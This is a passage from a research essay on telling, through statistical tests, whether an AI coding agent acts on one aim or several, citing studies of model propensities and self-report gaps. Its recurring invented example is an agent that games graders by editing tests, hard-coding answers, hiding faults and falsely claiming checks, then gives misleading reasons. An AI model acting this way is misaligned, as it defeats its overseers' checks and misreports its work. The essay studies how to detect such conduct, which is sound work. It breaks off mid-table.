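Psychologists have more often relied on a weaker sign, the *dissociation*, in which a change in conditions affects one task much more than another. The company might find that a new instruction raises the rate of editing from 50% to 88% in tasks marked by a program, but raises the rate of unmentioned faults only from 2% to 12% in tasks read by a person. The instruction would then seem to act on an aim that matters for one kind of task and hardly at all for the other.

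But one variable can do this. In the earlier formula for noisy choices, 1/(1 + e^(−d)), d is how much better cheating is than honest work. If d is θ for the program and θ − 4 for the reader, because cheating a person seems riskier, then raising θ from 0 to 2 gives exactly the figures above. Raising it from 4 to 6 increases program-marked editing only from 98.2% to 99.8%, but unmentioned faults from 50% to 88%. The same increase in θ now seems to act on the other task. Yet if unmentioned faults are plotted against program-marked editing, all four points lie on one rising curve, which is flat at first and then steep because the rate of program-marked editing can't go above 100%.

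In *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019) argue that many claims about separate mental processes rest on this mistake. Standard analyses compare the sizes of two effects, which makes sense only if both measures have the same linear relationship to the hidden variable. Any measure with a floor or a ceiling is likely to break that assumption.

One case that Stephens and colleagues examined is a 2005 experiment in which Evans and Curtis-Holmes asked people to judge whether arguments were logically valid. Some conclusions were believable and others weren't. Under time pressure, people relied more on whether they believed the conclusion and less on the logic, and psychologists took this as evidence for separate fast and slow kinds of reasoning. When Stephens and colleagues plotted the judgments made under time pressure against those made without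 it, the four points fell very close to one rising curve, so a single sense of how strong an argument is could have produced both sets of judgments.

They repeated the exercise on evidence that leading supporters of two-process theories had cited. For each data set, they found the closest set of points that kept the conditions in the same order on both measures, then simulated data from it to see how often chance would produce as bad a fit as the real data had. For reasoning, they ran 16 of these tests on data from nine papers. Most of the papers hadn't reported how much people varied, so the results depended on the standard deviation assumed for the missing values. Six tests rejected a single variable when it was 0.1, which is very small, and none did when it was 0.2 or 0.3.

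The other set of evidence concerned how people learn to sort pictures into categories, either by a rule that is easy to put into words or by one that isn't. Some factor supposedly affected the two kinds of learning differently in each of 13 data sets, but only one data set clearly ruled out a single variable. In that experiment, some people heard that they and a partner would earn a bonus only if they did well enough. This pressure hurt learning of the easily stated rule and helped learning of the other.

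These results are weaker evidence for a single variable than the title suggests, because failing to reject a single variable does not show that there is only one. Stephens and colleagues acknowledge that some of the experiments probably had too few conditions for the stricter test, including the one on time pressure, which had four.

They also warn that averages can mislead. An earlier state-trace study of category learning seemed to find two variables, but the finding disappeared when researchers separated people who had learned the task well from those who hadn't. The company could make the same mistake by pooling two versions of its agent, or easy tasks with hard ones. If an instruction changes the proportions of the pooled versions or tasks as well as how strongly the mark influences the agent, the plot will have two dimensions even though every task on its own follows one variable.

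### Moving the variable and watching the proportions

So far the company has only observed that its rates vary together. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt point out that a one-factor model may fit such correlations perfectly even if the latent variable has no effect and each indicator has its own causes and effects. They reserve the word *structural* for the stronger claim that anything affecting the indicators does so through the latent variable, and that only the latent variable has effects of its own. Researchers often assume this stronger claim after fitting only the one-factor model.

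The stronger claim has a consequence that one can test. Suppose the company picks half of its 200 sets of instructions at random and adds a notice that marks for this batch won't count. If the notice affects the four rates only by changing η, and Δη is the average change in η, then the average change in indicator i must be

Δᵢ = λᵢ Δη.

Dividing each change by its loading should therefore give the same number every time. In the table's passing case, the notice lowers η by half a standard deviation. In the failing case, it has the same effect on program-marked tasks but little effect on the others.

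| Indicator | Loading | Change (passes) | Change ÷ loading | Change (fails) | Change ÷ loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Edited tests | 0.9 | −0.45 | −0.5 | −0.45 | −0.5 |
| 2. Hard-coded answers | 0.8 | −0.40 | −0.5 | −0.40 | −0.5 |
| 3. Unmentioned faults | 0.7 | −0.35 | −0.5 | −0.07 | −0.1 |
| 4. False claims of checks | 0.6 | −0.30 | −0.5 | −0.06 | −0.1 |

An agent that passed the tetrad test could still produce the failing case. Perhaps every instruction that stressed marks also played down correctness. Two variables would then have varied together across all 200 sets, and the four rates would have looked like indicators of a single variable. The notice about marks affects only one of the two, so they no longer vary together.

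Under the structural model, the equation holds for any other variable, including later outcomes and variables that share a common cause with η, so testing it doesn't require an experiment. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied the test to a short questionnaire on life satisfaction and to later deaths among the respondents. If only a single quantity, life satisfaction, mattered, the gap on each question between those who died and those who survived should have been proportional to that question's loading. The data gave strong evidence against this, although researchers routinely add the answers into one score.

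Estimating the loadings requires at least three indicators and some assumptions about the errors, so they also give a version that doesn't use estimated loadings. According to the equation, two interventions that act through the same variable must change the indicators in the same ratio. If one intervention changes two indicators by −0.45 and −0.35, for instance, the other could change them by −0.18 and −0.14. If it changed them by −0.18 and −0.30 instead, that would count against a single variable, whatever the loadings are.

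A failure doesn't by itself mean there are two aims. Suppose the company tells the agent never to change a test file. The agent stops editing test files, but it wants marks as much as before and may hard-code more answers to compensate. The proportions are then badly wrong even though there is only one aim, because the instruction acted directly on one indicator. The notice about marks is a better intervention because it doesn't mention any particular way of cheating.

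Like the comparison of effect sizes that Stephens and colleagues criticise, the proportions are reliable only if each rate changes in a straight line with the hidden variable. In the earlier example, a change of 2 in θ raised one rate by 38 percentage points and the other by only 10. Converting the rates to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), makes both changes 2, but only because we used that formula to invent the example. With a real agent, nobody knows which conversion is right. State-trace analysis assumes less, so if the two methods disagree when some rates are near 0% or 100%, the company should trust the state-trace plot.

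### Two things that vary may serve one aim

The plot in the three-condition example ruled out a single variable, but not a single aim. In condition C, marks mattered more, but the agent was also told that a senior engineer would read the code. An agent that wanted only marks would edit more tests, because it could still fool the program, and hide fewer faults, because the engineer might find them. The value of a mark and the risk of losing it both changed, and both would affect how an agent with that one aim behaved.

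*State trace analysis* (Ashby and Bamber, 2022) uses a cannon to show that sensible people will disagree about how many processes are at work even when the number of variables is clear. Suppose we fire the cannon with different angles, amounts of gunpowder and weights of ball, and record how high each ball goes, how long it stays in the air and how far it travels. Two variables, the ball's upward and forward speeds as it leaves the barrel, determine all three results. One person may count a single process, the flight of a ball under Newton's laws. Another may count two, the explosion that sets the speed and the barrel that sets the direction. A third may count vertical motion, which gravity affects, and horizontal motion, which it doesn't.

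The method counts the numbers that vary, called parameters, but Ashby and Bamber argue that it can't count the systems those parameters belong to. By their definition, two tasks share a system if changing any parameter affects performance on both or on neither. They prove that almost any plot from a one-system model could also come from a model with several systems, and vice versa. The only exceptions are plots with a perfectly flat or vertical stretch, where one measure changes and the other stays the same. Telling a flat stretch from a very slightly sloping one would take an enormous amount of data.

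The cannon example also shows that the choice of measures matters. Their equations give the greatest height as gt²/8, where t is the time in the air and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A ball that stays up for four seconds reaches about 20 metres and one that stays up for six reaches about 44, however far they travel. Someone who recorded only height and time would see a single rising curve and miss the forward speed. Adding distance spreads the points over a surface. Ashby and Bamber therefore recommend a third measure, which makes it possible to distinguish one varying parameter from two, and two from three or more.

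A single network can produce the separate curves that psychologists had often taken as a sign of separate systems. Yeates, Wills and colleagues (2014) showed this in *State-trace analysis* with a machine whose construction is fully known, a simple recurrent network. This is a small neural network that feeds part of its own previous state back in as input. Changing only its learning rate, which is how far it adjusts after each error, produced plots with several separate curves. A simpler network with a single layer produced one curve. State-trace plots usually follow performance over the course of learning, so the amount of training presumably varied too. Two varying quantities would then explain the separate curves without a second system.

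A second dimension gives the company reason to look for a second aim, but doesn't prove there is one. The company first has to find out what else varied. If the points fall on one curve again when the agent believes the risk of discovery is the same in every condition, the second variable was a belief. If they don't, a second aim becomes more plausible.

### Can we assume that a measure never changes direction?

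The state-trace argument also requires each measure to either always rise or always fall as the latent variable increases. Ashby (2014) criticized the use of this method to count cognitive systems in *Is State-Trace Analysis an Appropriate Tool*, partly because a measure may peak in the middle of the variable's range. He and Bamber later gave an example. Suppose a person divides their attention between two features of a picture. They do better on a task that depends on one feature as they give that feature more attention. They do best on a task that depends equally on both features when they split their attention evenly. Plotting the two scores against each other gives a curve that rises and then falls, even though only the division of attention varies.

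Dunn, Kalish and Newell (2014), in *State-trace analysis can be an appropriate tool*, reply that researchers assume very little when they assume that a measure moves in only one direction as the latent variable increases. They argue that if a better score could reflect more of the latent variable, less of it or no change, no experiment on hidden processes would mean anything. When a measure peaks in the middle, they think researchers should usually find a better one. In a detection task, for example, the share of correct answers is highest when participants are moderately willing to say yes, but the rates of correct and mistaken "yes" answers both rise steadily with that willingness.

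Dunn and colleagues seem to answer the objection, at least where the company can choose what to measure. A stronger wish for marks seems unlikely to make the agent edit fewer tests when it believes a program will accept the edits. The quality of its code is a worse measure, because a mild interest in marks might improve the code while a strong one might lead to cheating. The company should therefore plot the rates of particular acts rather than overall quality.

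There is less disagreement about counting systems than the titles suggest. Dunn and colleagues accept that the method can't count systems directly, partly because nobody has defined a system well enough. They defend the method as one source of evidence about how many latent variables an experiment has affected.

### How two aims can look like one

A single curve is also ambiguous. Dunn and colleagues describe three ways a model with several latent variables can produce one, and the company could encounter any of them.

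The conditions may affect only one of the variables. If the company changes only the importance of marks, a separate aim of writing correct code may stay the same and go undetected. Or the conditions may change both variables together, as when every instruction that stresses marks also plays down correctness. Or both measures may combine the variables in the same way. If edited tests and hard-coded answers each depend on how far the wish for marks exceeds the wish for correct code, a plot of one against the other would show only that difference.

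The obvious remedy is to test other conditions, since two variables would be increasingly unlikely to produce a single curve with every new set. Sometimes the company can also learn more from data it already has. In work on how Chinese participants recognise faces of their own and other races, *Multiple latent variables but functionally dependent output mappings* proposes plotting the same results again with a different factor on the axes. If there is only one hidden variable, the points should still form a single curve. The company could plot tasks with a tight deadline against tasks without one, instead of program-marked against human-read, and check whether the points still do so.

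Two variables can also merge because they influence each other. VanderWeele and Batty (2020), in *On the dimensional indeterminacy of one-wave factor analysis under causal effects*, study latent variables that change over time. With two of them, a simple version is

η₁(t) = 0.9η₁(t−1) + 0.1η₂(t−1)

η₂(t) = 0.1η₁(t−1) + 0.9η₂(t−1).

At each step, the two variables move towards each other by equal amounts, so their sum stays the same and the difference between them shrinks by a fifth. If they start at 2 and 0, they reach 1.8 and 0.2 after one step and about 1.11 and 0.89 after ten. Across many people whose two variables start out unrelated and equally spread, the correlation between them is 0.22 after one step, 0.81 after five and 0.98 after ten. By then the tetrad products differ by less than 5%, and someone who measured everybody once would conclude that there was a single variable.

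VanderWeele and Batty prove a more general version, assuming that the process settles down and that outside disturbances fade quickly enough, which they admit isn't always realistic. Their main example is anxiety and depression. A 1993 study by Feldman analysed questionnaires on both and concluded that the questionnaires might measure a general negative mood. But long-term studies have found that each condition makes the other more likely later. Two distinct conditions that increase each other's likelihood would give the same questionnaire results as one general mood.

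Finding two factors in a single measurement counts against a single hidden variable, but finding one factor doesn't rule out two variables that are causally linked.

It is unclear how far this applies to the coding agent, because its internal numbers normally stay fixed after training. Two aims could still have strengthened each other during training, for instance if code that passed every test usually also pleased human raters. The result is most relevant when a company compares many models, each measured once after training. The company could then measure copies saved at earlier stages, when the aims may not have merged yet, or use an intervention that should affect only one aim.

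### Behaviour first, then the report

None of the four rates is a self-report, and the company should leave self-reports out until it has tested the actions on their own. Suppose it also asks the agent, under each set of instructions, how much it cares about the mark and how much it would mind a low one. Training the agent to sound modest might affect both answers but none of the four rates. If the company then analyses all six measures together, it may find two latent variables and wrongly conclude that the agent has two aims, when the second variable reflects only how the agent talks.

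If the four rates fit one variable, and an intervention moves them in the right proportions, the company can add the two answers to the analysis. It needs at least two because of the problem with a lone indicator, and it should word the questions differently so that the answers don't agree just because the questions sound alike. Suppose the answers have loadings of 0.5 and 0.4 on the variable behind the actions. The notice that marks won't count, which lowered that variable by half a standard deviation, should then lower the answers by 0.25 and 0.20. If the actions change as before but the answers don't, the answers depend on something other than the variable that drives the cheating, as we would expect from a misdescribed single motive.

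If two variables are needed to explain the four rates even when the agent's beliefs and abilities are the same throughout, several aims become the better explanation. The company can then check which variable the agent's answers about itself correlate with. They might correlate with its conduct in tasks that people read, and hardly at all with its conduct in tasks that a program marks. The agent's account of itself would then be a fair guide to one of its aims.

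Even answers that pass every test can be false. If the agent claims to care least about marks under the instructions that make it cheat most, its answers have negative loadings. The tetrads still vanish and the changes are still proportional, because neither test depends on the sign of the loadings. Putting every measure on a common scale also removes each measure's average, so the tests can't detect an agent that always rates its interest in marks far too low. The company therefore has to check the sign of each loading and compare the agent's answers, before rescaling, with what it did.

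## Does a model's behaviour follow one variable across contexts?

Several groups have run factor analyses on language models, but most compared many models with one another, and the company has only one agent. Comparing different models can give the opposite answer to comparing one model's behaviour across contexts. The invented figures below are for three agents from different developers, each working first under ordinary instructions and then under instructions that stress marks.

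| Agent | Tests edited: ordinary → marks stressed | Faults unmentioned: ordinary → marks stressed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% → 20% | 10% → 5% |
| B | 40% → 50% | 30% → 25% |
| C | 70% → 80% | 50% → 45% |

If we average each agent's two conditions and compare the agents, the two rates rise together in a perfectly straight line, so a single factor explains all the differences between the agents' averages. Within every agent, though, stressing marks raises one rate and lowers the other. The factor may reflect how much of each agent's training used automatic marking. That would explain why the agents differ, but the factor needn't correspond to anything that drives an individual agent's behaviour.

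A comparison between models can also miss an aim completely, if all the models have it equally strongly.

### Comparing many models

In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 345,667 published records of agents at work and analysed a sample of 27,803, from 80 models on 12 kinds of task. A language model labelled every step, for example as planning or analysis, and a program counted types of words. This gave 318 features, such as how often an agent plans or writes "we".

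They then subtracted the average effect of each kind of task and each harness (the software that connects a model to its tools). They kept the 79 features that were stable within a task, ranked the models similarly across tasks, and separated the models from one another. Factor analysis of the models' averages found two factors in what the agents did and four in how they wrote. A "planful" model, for instance, announces its next move at almost every step, while a "deliberate" one analyses what it just saw before it acts.

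These filters make sense for describing how models differ, but they remove much of the evidence that could distinguish one aim from two. Of the 179 features that were stable within tasks, 61 failed the check across tasks. Suppose one model edited tests mainly when a program marked its work, and another mainly when a person marked it. The ranking of the models would then change from task to task, and the feature would fail that check. A feature could also pass the filters with as little as a tenth of its remaining variation lying between models. The rest would be variation among runs of the same model, which averaging removes.

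The six factors also describe working style more than aims. A planful agent might plan an honest repair or plan to change the 17 to a 16. Still, Zhao and colleagues did find further evidence of a gap between what models report about themselves and how they behave. The factors' correlations with the models' self-reported Big Five scores had an average absolute value of 0.11, and none was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

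Such gaps may appear because researchers use questionnaires written for people. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this with 300 new items about things language models do, such as adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. Their answers fell into five factors, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. The factors were almost identical in the two halves of the data.

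Contreras also collected 2,500 open-ended answers from the same models and had 151 people rate a sample of them for the same five qualities. The correlation between the models' self-reports and people's ratings averaged only 0.09. People's ratings correlated at 0.51 with those of a panel of language models, which suggests they weren't just guessing. The correlation between self-reports and people's ratings was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, but even that estimate was too uncertain to exclude zero. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

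The five factors are therefore real regularities in how models describe themselves, but they are poor evidence about what the models do. They may not carry over to another kind of question. When Contreras asked about the same tendencies through short scenarios, the models' ranking was unrelated to their ranking by self-description.

In *Machine individuality* (2026), Kriegmair and Wulff separated a model's general habits from its reactions to particular cases. They had ten models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how pleasant a word is or how strongly it suggests one gender. They treated each rating as a sum,

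y = μ + τ(word) + β(model) + ι(model, word) + ε,

where μ is the overall average, τ is what the models agree on about the word, β is a model's tendency to give high or low ratings to everything, and ε is noise. The remaining term, ι, captures how one model's rating of one word departs from what the other terms predict. It accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for gender. These departures also hung together. A model's departures on one scale were easier to predict from its own departures on the other scales than from those of other models.

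This is good evidence that models differ in more than a general leaning toward high or low numbers. But ι compares each model with the other nine, and the models only rated words. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether their measure predicts behaviour. If we replaced words with coding tasks and ratings with editing rates, a large ι would show only that an agent edits unusually often in certain tasks. An agent that wants only marks would do that wherever editing raises its marks, and so would an agent with a second aim.

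### Varying one model

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) came closer to the company's question in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They made many versions of one model and studied how the versions differed, then did the same with two more models. The three were Qwen3.5-9B, its base model, and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

The researchers tried to strengthen each of 24 propensities, such as power-seeking, sycophancy and cooperation, by instructing the model, showing it eight examples, training it on 50 examples, or rewarding answers that displayed the propensity. Not every method suited every model, and some attempts failed, which left 73 to 89 successful versions of each model. A language model then scored every version on all the propensities. If strengthening power-seeking also tends to strengthen sycophancy, the two will end up in the same factor.

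The factor analysis covered 19 of the propensities and found three factors that together explain about half of the variance. One groups narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk-taking, power-seeking and sycophancy. Another has agreeableness and care for the user at one end and punitiveness and spite at the other. The third groups honesty and humility with cooperation and rule-based ethics. All three recurred in each model, with a similarity of at least 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. In shuffled data, the similarity exceeded 0.58 only one time in twenty.

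All the versions of a model start from the same network, so differences between developers can't produce these factors. When telling a model to seek power also makes it flatter its users, the link must come from that model or from the way the researchers changed it. A comparison of 80 finished models can't narrow down the causes that far.

The result counts against the simplest one-variable account, in which a model's good and bad conduct all move along a single scale, but it doesn't show that the model has three aims. The factors describe directions in which researchers can push a model. An unaltered model stays at one point on each, and we can't learn what steers it there from the directions alone. Several varying quantities can also come from one process, as with the cannon. For example, a model that wanted only approval might flatter users who like flattery and show care to users who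 like care.

The number of factors, three, is also uncertain. A standard method of choosing the number supported three for the two Qwen models but four for Nemotron. When Hunter and colleagues used only the model versions they had trained, with examples, to show more of a propensity, the method supported one or two, though they had at most 18 such versions of any model. Self-preservation, which one might expect to reveal an aim, was only weakly associated with any of the factors.

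The agreement between models is also weaker evidence for a single variable than it looks, because two of the three models are closely related and Hunter and colleagues used the same training examples and the same judge for all of them. When they trained on examples, the side effects on other propensities had a correlation of 0.71 across models. Within one model, the side effects of training on examples and training with rewards had a correlation of only 0.42. If a propensity were one variable that every method increased, its side effects should keep roughly the same proportions across methods. Much of the pattern seems to come from the method and the examples.

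Training can also move traits together for reasons unrelated to the propensity. When Hunter and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on examples chosen to show nothing in particular, its traits still shifted about half as much as in a typical side effect. Across all the trained versions, the average shift was toward the base model, as if further training partly undid the post-training. The researchers subtracted each method's average effect before looking for factors, but versions that drifted further than average would still differ on many traits at once, which could look like a shared cause.

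They tried once to find the factors inside a model, in an earlier version of the study that used Qwen3-8B-Base and six behavioural factors. For each propensity, they measured how training changed the model's internal activations. After they removed the change common to all the training runs, the changes for behaviourally opposite propensities pointed in opposite directions no more than those for random pairs did. Only one of the six factors reappeared in the activations more clearly than chance would predict.

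Using a single judge is another weakness. A second language model's scores correlated with the first's at 0.92, but two judges can share a bias. Contreras found that models' reports of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with language-model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. With 25 models, that difference is barely significant, but it is a reason to have people score some of the answers.

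### Do models choose consistently between tasks?

Economists would look for a single aim by checking whether one ranking can explain a model's choices. In 2025 Mazeika and colleagues asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in global poverty. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mazeika's group found stronger and more coherent preferences in more capable models. These were only stated preferences, because the models' answers did not bring about either outcome.

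Wang and colleagues therefore made 20 models act on their choices. In one experiment, a model picked which of two questions to answer and then answered it. In another, it picked one of two professional tasks and started on it. The researchers stopped the work after 300 tokens (fragments of text), but the model had no information about this limit when it chose.

The study measured incoherence by how often a model's choices between pairs of three options formed a circle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which no single ranking can fit. A model choosing at random would form a circle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice are circles. Circles became rarer as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67.

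Part of this trend arises because some models tend to pick whichever option comes first. The researchers randomised the order, so a model that always picked the first option would produce circles as often as one choosing at random. Without the six most biased models, the correlation for questions was −0.60, and a version based only on the models' rank order was no longer significant. For the professional tasks, the correlation weakened to −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all the models because they consider choices incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for judging how predictable a model is, but for learning about its aims, it seems better to leave out models that mostly choose by position.

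The trend compares models, but each model's ranking comes from its own choices. Some of these rankings show preferences that a model would be unlikely to mention. All 20 models avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The average effect was 310 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which means that if two questions differed only in this respect, a model would pick the more comfortable one about 86% of the time. A model could call itself honest, answer honestly whenever it had to, and still avoid such questions when it had a choice.

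However, a model can rank its options coherently within each setting and still have different aims across settings. For example, a coding agent could have one aim for programs and another for people without showing circular preferences in either setting. Wang and colleagues fitted separate rankings to the questions and the professional tasks, so their count of circular preferences can't detect a change of aim between the two.

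### Different preferences, or imperfect decisions?

When one ranking doesn't fit a model's choices across settings, the model may have different preferences in different settings, or it may have the same preferences and plan badly. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tried to estimate both the preferences and the quality of planning at once. They studied Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B separately, and instructed each one to adopt 24 different sets of priorities. This within-model design is quite close to the company's use of 200 sets of instructions.

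The models played three games with a scripted partner whose rule they knew. In the public goods game, each player receives ten tokens a round and decides how many to contribute. Contributing lowers the player's own earnings but raises the pair's total. In the collective-risk game, players may lose tokens if their combined contributions are too small. In the common-pool game, they draw on a shared stock that can collapse. Every game also affected an imaginary environment, but those effects earned neither player any tokens.

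Leaving out a scaling constant, Abels and colleagues gave each outcome the value

U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + vE,

where X is the model's own earnings, Y is the partner's and E is the effect on the environment. The weights m, q and v measure how much the model cares about earnings, equality and the environment, and a is the share of its concern for earnings that goes to the partner. A negative q would mean that it likes inequality. The sizes of m, q and v must add up to 1, because otherwise doubling all the weights would look the same as choosing more carefully.

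Imperfect decisions enter through five further numbers. They measure how reliably the model picks the better option, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only at the current round, how strongly it tends to repeat its last move, and how often it chooses at random. The chance of an action is then

P = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)P_full + ωP_one] + ε/n,

where n is the number of available actions, ε is the rate of random choices and ω is the chance of looking only at the current round. P_full and P_one are the chances of the action when the model plans to the end of the game and when it looks at one round. Both come from a version of the earlier formula for noisy choices that allows more than two options.

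Preferences and planning are hard to separate, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose each token a model contributes returns 0.5 tokens to the model and gives 0.8 to its partner, who copies the model's last contribution. A selfish model that considers only the current round contributes nothing, because it loses 0.5 on each token. A selfish model that plans ahead contributes everything, because the partner will copy it and the model will receive 0.8 per token in the next round. If it discounts the next round by a factor δ, it contributes when 0.8δ > 0.5, or δ > 0.625.

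A selfish model can look generous because it plans well, but it will stop contributing in the last round, when there is no later reward. A model that cares only about earnings, its own and others', will still contribute in the last round if 0.8a is greater than 0.5(1 − a), where a is the weight it gives to others' earnings. This requires a to be above about 0.38.

Abels and colleagues compared the games with 15 sets of simpler choices, such as dividing money between oneself and someone else. Without instructions about priorities, the models gave their partner's earnings about as much weight as their own in the simple choices, but almost none in the games. They also gave less weight to the environment in the games. The difference persisted in the last round, where the models earned more for themselves than their simple choices predicted. Poor planning therefore can't explain it, and random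 errors shouldn't keep favouring the model's own earnings.

Whether this result suggests one aim or several depends on how we classify the simple choices. If dividing imaginary money is self-report, the models described themselves as more generous than they were, which fits a misdescribed single motive. If dividing it is behaviour, the models acted on different priorities in different settings, as we would expect from plural aims. We can't tell from the experiment which reading is right, because neither kind of choice had consequences outside the conversation.

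Within the games, one set of weights did better. For models with assigned priorities, the weights Abels and colleagues estimated from one game generally correlated with those from another about as strongly as the assigned priorities did, and sometimes more strongly. When they applied all the numbers fitted in one game unchanged to another, they usually predicted choices at least as well as by assuming that the model followed its instructions perfectly. These results suggest a stable set of preferences across settings, but the instructions ranged from pure selfishness to caring only about the environment, and such extremes make high correlations easier to get. Abels and colleagues also transferred the preferences and the decision errors together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the predictions' success.

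Transfer was limited for one of the assigned priorities. Models told to care only about the environment should have had an environmental weight of 1. The average estimate was 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.99 in the collective-risk game, but only 0.42 in the common-pool game. The models may have followed the instruction less in that game, or the game may separate motives poorly, since taking less from the stock can both protect the environment and raise the model's own earnings.

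Abels and colleagues tested whether they needed both parts of the theory by predicting choices in scenarios they hadn't used for fitting. Their predictions were better when they fitted both the preferences and the decision errors than when they held the preferences at their assigned values or assumed nearly perfect decisions. Inconsistent choices therefore seem to come partly from preferences that differ from the instructions and partly from imperfect decisions. The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't find a unique division between the two, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised. The division depends partly on the assumed formulas and starting probabilities.

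The games also avoid a difficulty that the company can't, because the models knew exactly how their partner would behave. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, dealt with uncertain beliefs by asking about them separately. They gave models medical cases and asked for the probability that the patient had a condition, and in another prompt asked for a diagnosis. From the two answers they worked out how bad the model treated a missed illness as being, compared with a false alarm. Without the option of deferring, a model should diagnose the illness when its probability exceeds

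c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN),

where c_FP is the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a miss. If a miss is four times as bad, the threshold is 20%. The models' choices were fairly consistent with costs estimated in this way, but the models struggled to describe those costs accurately.

### Which test-editing rates would count as one variable?

The company can use the same approach. It first estimates how many marks the agent should expect to gain by editing a test in each setting, after allowing for the risk of discovery. The table gives invented editing rates for three agents. The first wants only marks and plans ahead. The second wants marks when a program grades its code, but wants the code to be correct when a person reads it. The third wants only marks and considers only the current step.

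| Who marks the work | Expected gain from editing | One aim, plans ahead | Two aims | One aim, looks one step ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | +40 marks | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Careless reader | +20 marks | 73% | 5% | 73% |
| Attentive reader, checks at once | −40 marks | 12% | 5% | 12% |
| Attentive reader, checks at the end of the project | −40 marks | 12% | 5% | 88% |

One variable, the expected gain in marks, can explain rates as different as 88%, 73% and 12%. All three come from the formula for noisy choices, with d equal to the expected gain divided by 20. The company could estimate the divisor, 20, from the rates for the program and the reader who checks at once, then predict 73% for the careless reader before running the trial. If the agent edits in only 5% of the careless reader's tasks, the gain in marks doesn't explain its behaviour, and a second aim becomes more likely.

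Another check is to change how much marks matter. If an instruction makes each mark matter twice as much, d doubles everywhere, and the rates for the program, the careless reader and the reader who checks at once should become 98%, 88% and 2%. If the rate for the program rises to 98% while the others stay at 5%, the instruction affects something that matters only when a program marks the work.

The company could mistakenly conclude that the short-sighted agent has different aims for the two attentive readers. The agent wants marks from both, but it edits 12% of the time for one and 88% for the other, who reads at the end of the project, because it overlooks a penalty that comes later. The company can check by having the second reader review each piece of work straight away, much as Abels and colleagues looked at the last round. If the editing then falls to 12%, the difference came from planning.

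Rates in between are harder to interpret. Suppose the agent edits 60% of the time for the careless reader. With 100 tasks, this is about three standard errors below the predicted 73%, so the difference probably isn't due to chance. But we would expect this rate if the agent thought that editing would gain it 8 marks instead of 20, perhaps because it thinks the reader is more careful than the company assumes. The company should ask the agent, in a separate conversation, how likely such a reader is to notice an altered test. If its answer implies a gain of about 8 marks, one variable can still explain its behaviour.

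## Does changing the stated reason change the behaviour?

When the coding agent changes a 17 to a 16 in a test, it usually gives a reason, such as "the expected value was wrong". If that is its real reason, it should stop editing the test when shown proof that the test is right.

To check this, the company first finds the fact the reason depends on, here the doubt about the expected value. It then writes two versions of each task, identical except that one includes a short calculation proving that the expected value, 17, is correct. It runs each version a few hundred times and compares the editing rates. It tests the rival motive the same way, telling the agent in half of the runs that nobody will record the mark. Suppose the proof lowers the editing rate from 60% to 57%, which could be chance, and the notice about marks lowers it from 60% to 10%. The editing then depends on whether the mark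 is recorded, and hardly at all on the reason the agent gave.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) measures how faithful a model's explanations are by how closely two numbers agree for each concept in a question. One is the concept's causal effect, meaning how much the model's answers change when the concept changes. The other is the effect implied by the model's explanations, which depends on how often they cite the concept. An explanation can be unfaithful because it cites a concept that made no difference to the answer or leaves out one that did.

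### An invented two-by-two experiment

Suppose the company runs the agent with and without a human reader, and with and without a program that marks the code. In each of the four settings, half the tasks include the proof that the test is right. The table gives invented editing rates for three possible agents, first without the proof and then with it.

| Human reader | Automated marking | Wants only marks | Has two aims | Weighs several motives |
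|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 12% → 12% | 45% → 5% | 50% → 30% |
| Yes | Yes | 50% → 50% | 45% → 5% | 65% → 45% |
| No | Yes | 88% → 88% | 88% → 86% | 80% → 60% |
| No | No | 5% → 5% | 45% → 5% | 50% → 30% |

The proof makes no difference to the agent that wants only marks. It edits more when a program marks the code, though the increase is smaller if a reader might notice. If this agent says it edits tests because they are mistaken, it has misdescribed a single motive.

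The agent with two aims nearly stops editing when it sees the proof, except when a program marks code that nobody reads. Its explanation correctly describes only one of its aims. The high starting rate doesn't explain the exception, because the proof lowers the log-odds of editing by 2.7 in the other three settings but by only 0.2 in this one. If the proof had worked equally well here, the rate would have fallen from 88% to about 32%.

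For the agent that weighs several motives, the proof lowers the editing rate by 20 percentage points in every condition, but the agent still edits often. Its explanation is therefore correct but incomplete. Marks account for some of the remaining editing, since the rate is higher whenever a program marks the code. But the agent still edits 30% of the time when it knows the test is right, nobody is reading and there is no mark to win, so something else must contribute, perhaps a wish to finish the task.

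### When one reason hides another

A reason can seem to have no effect because another reason is enough to produce the same behaviour. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Aditya and Gerson found an example with the open-source model Kimi K2.5. They asked it to improve an email seeking investment for a company in Myanmar. One of the company's files disclosed that its largest client used the product to watch an ethnic minority. The model added a warning about this to the email in 65% of runs, but never when the researchers replaced the disclosure with harmless material.

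They then changed the facts behind one possible reason at a time. In separate runs, they made the model justify each of its edits to the email.

| Possible reason | What the researchers changed | Runs with a warning | Justifications citing the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
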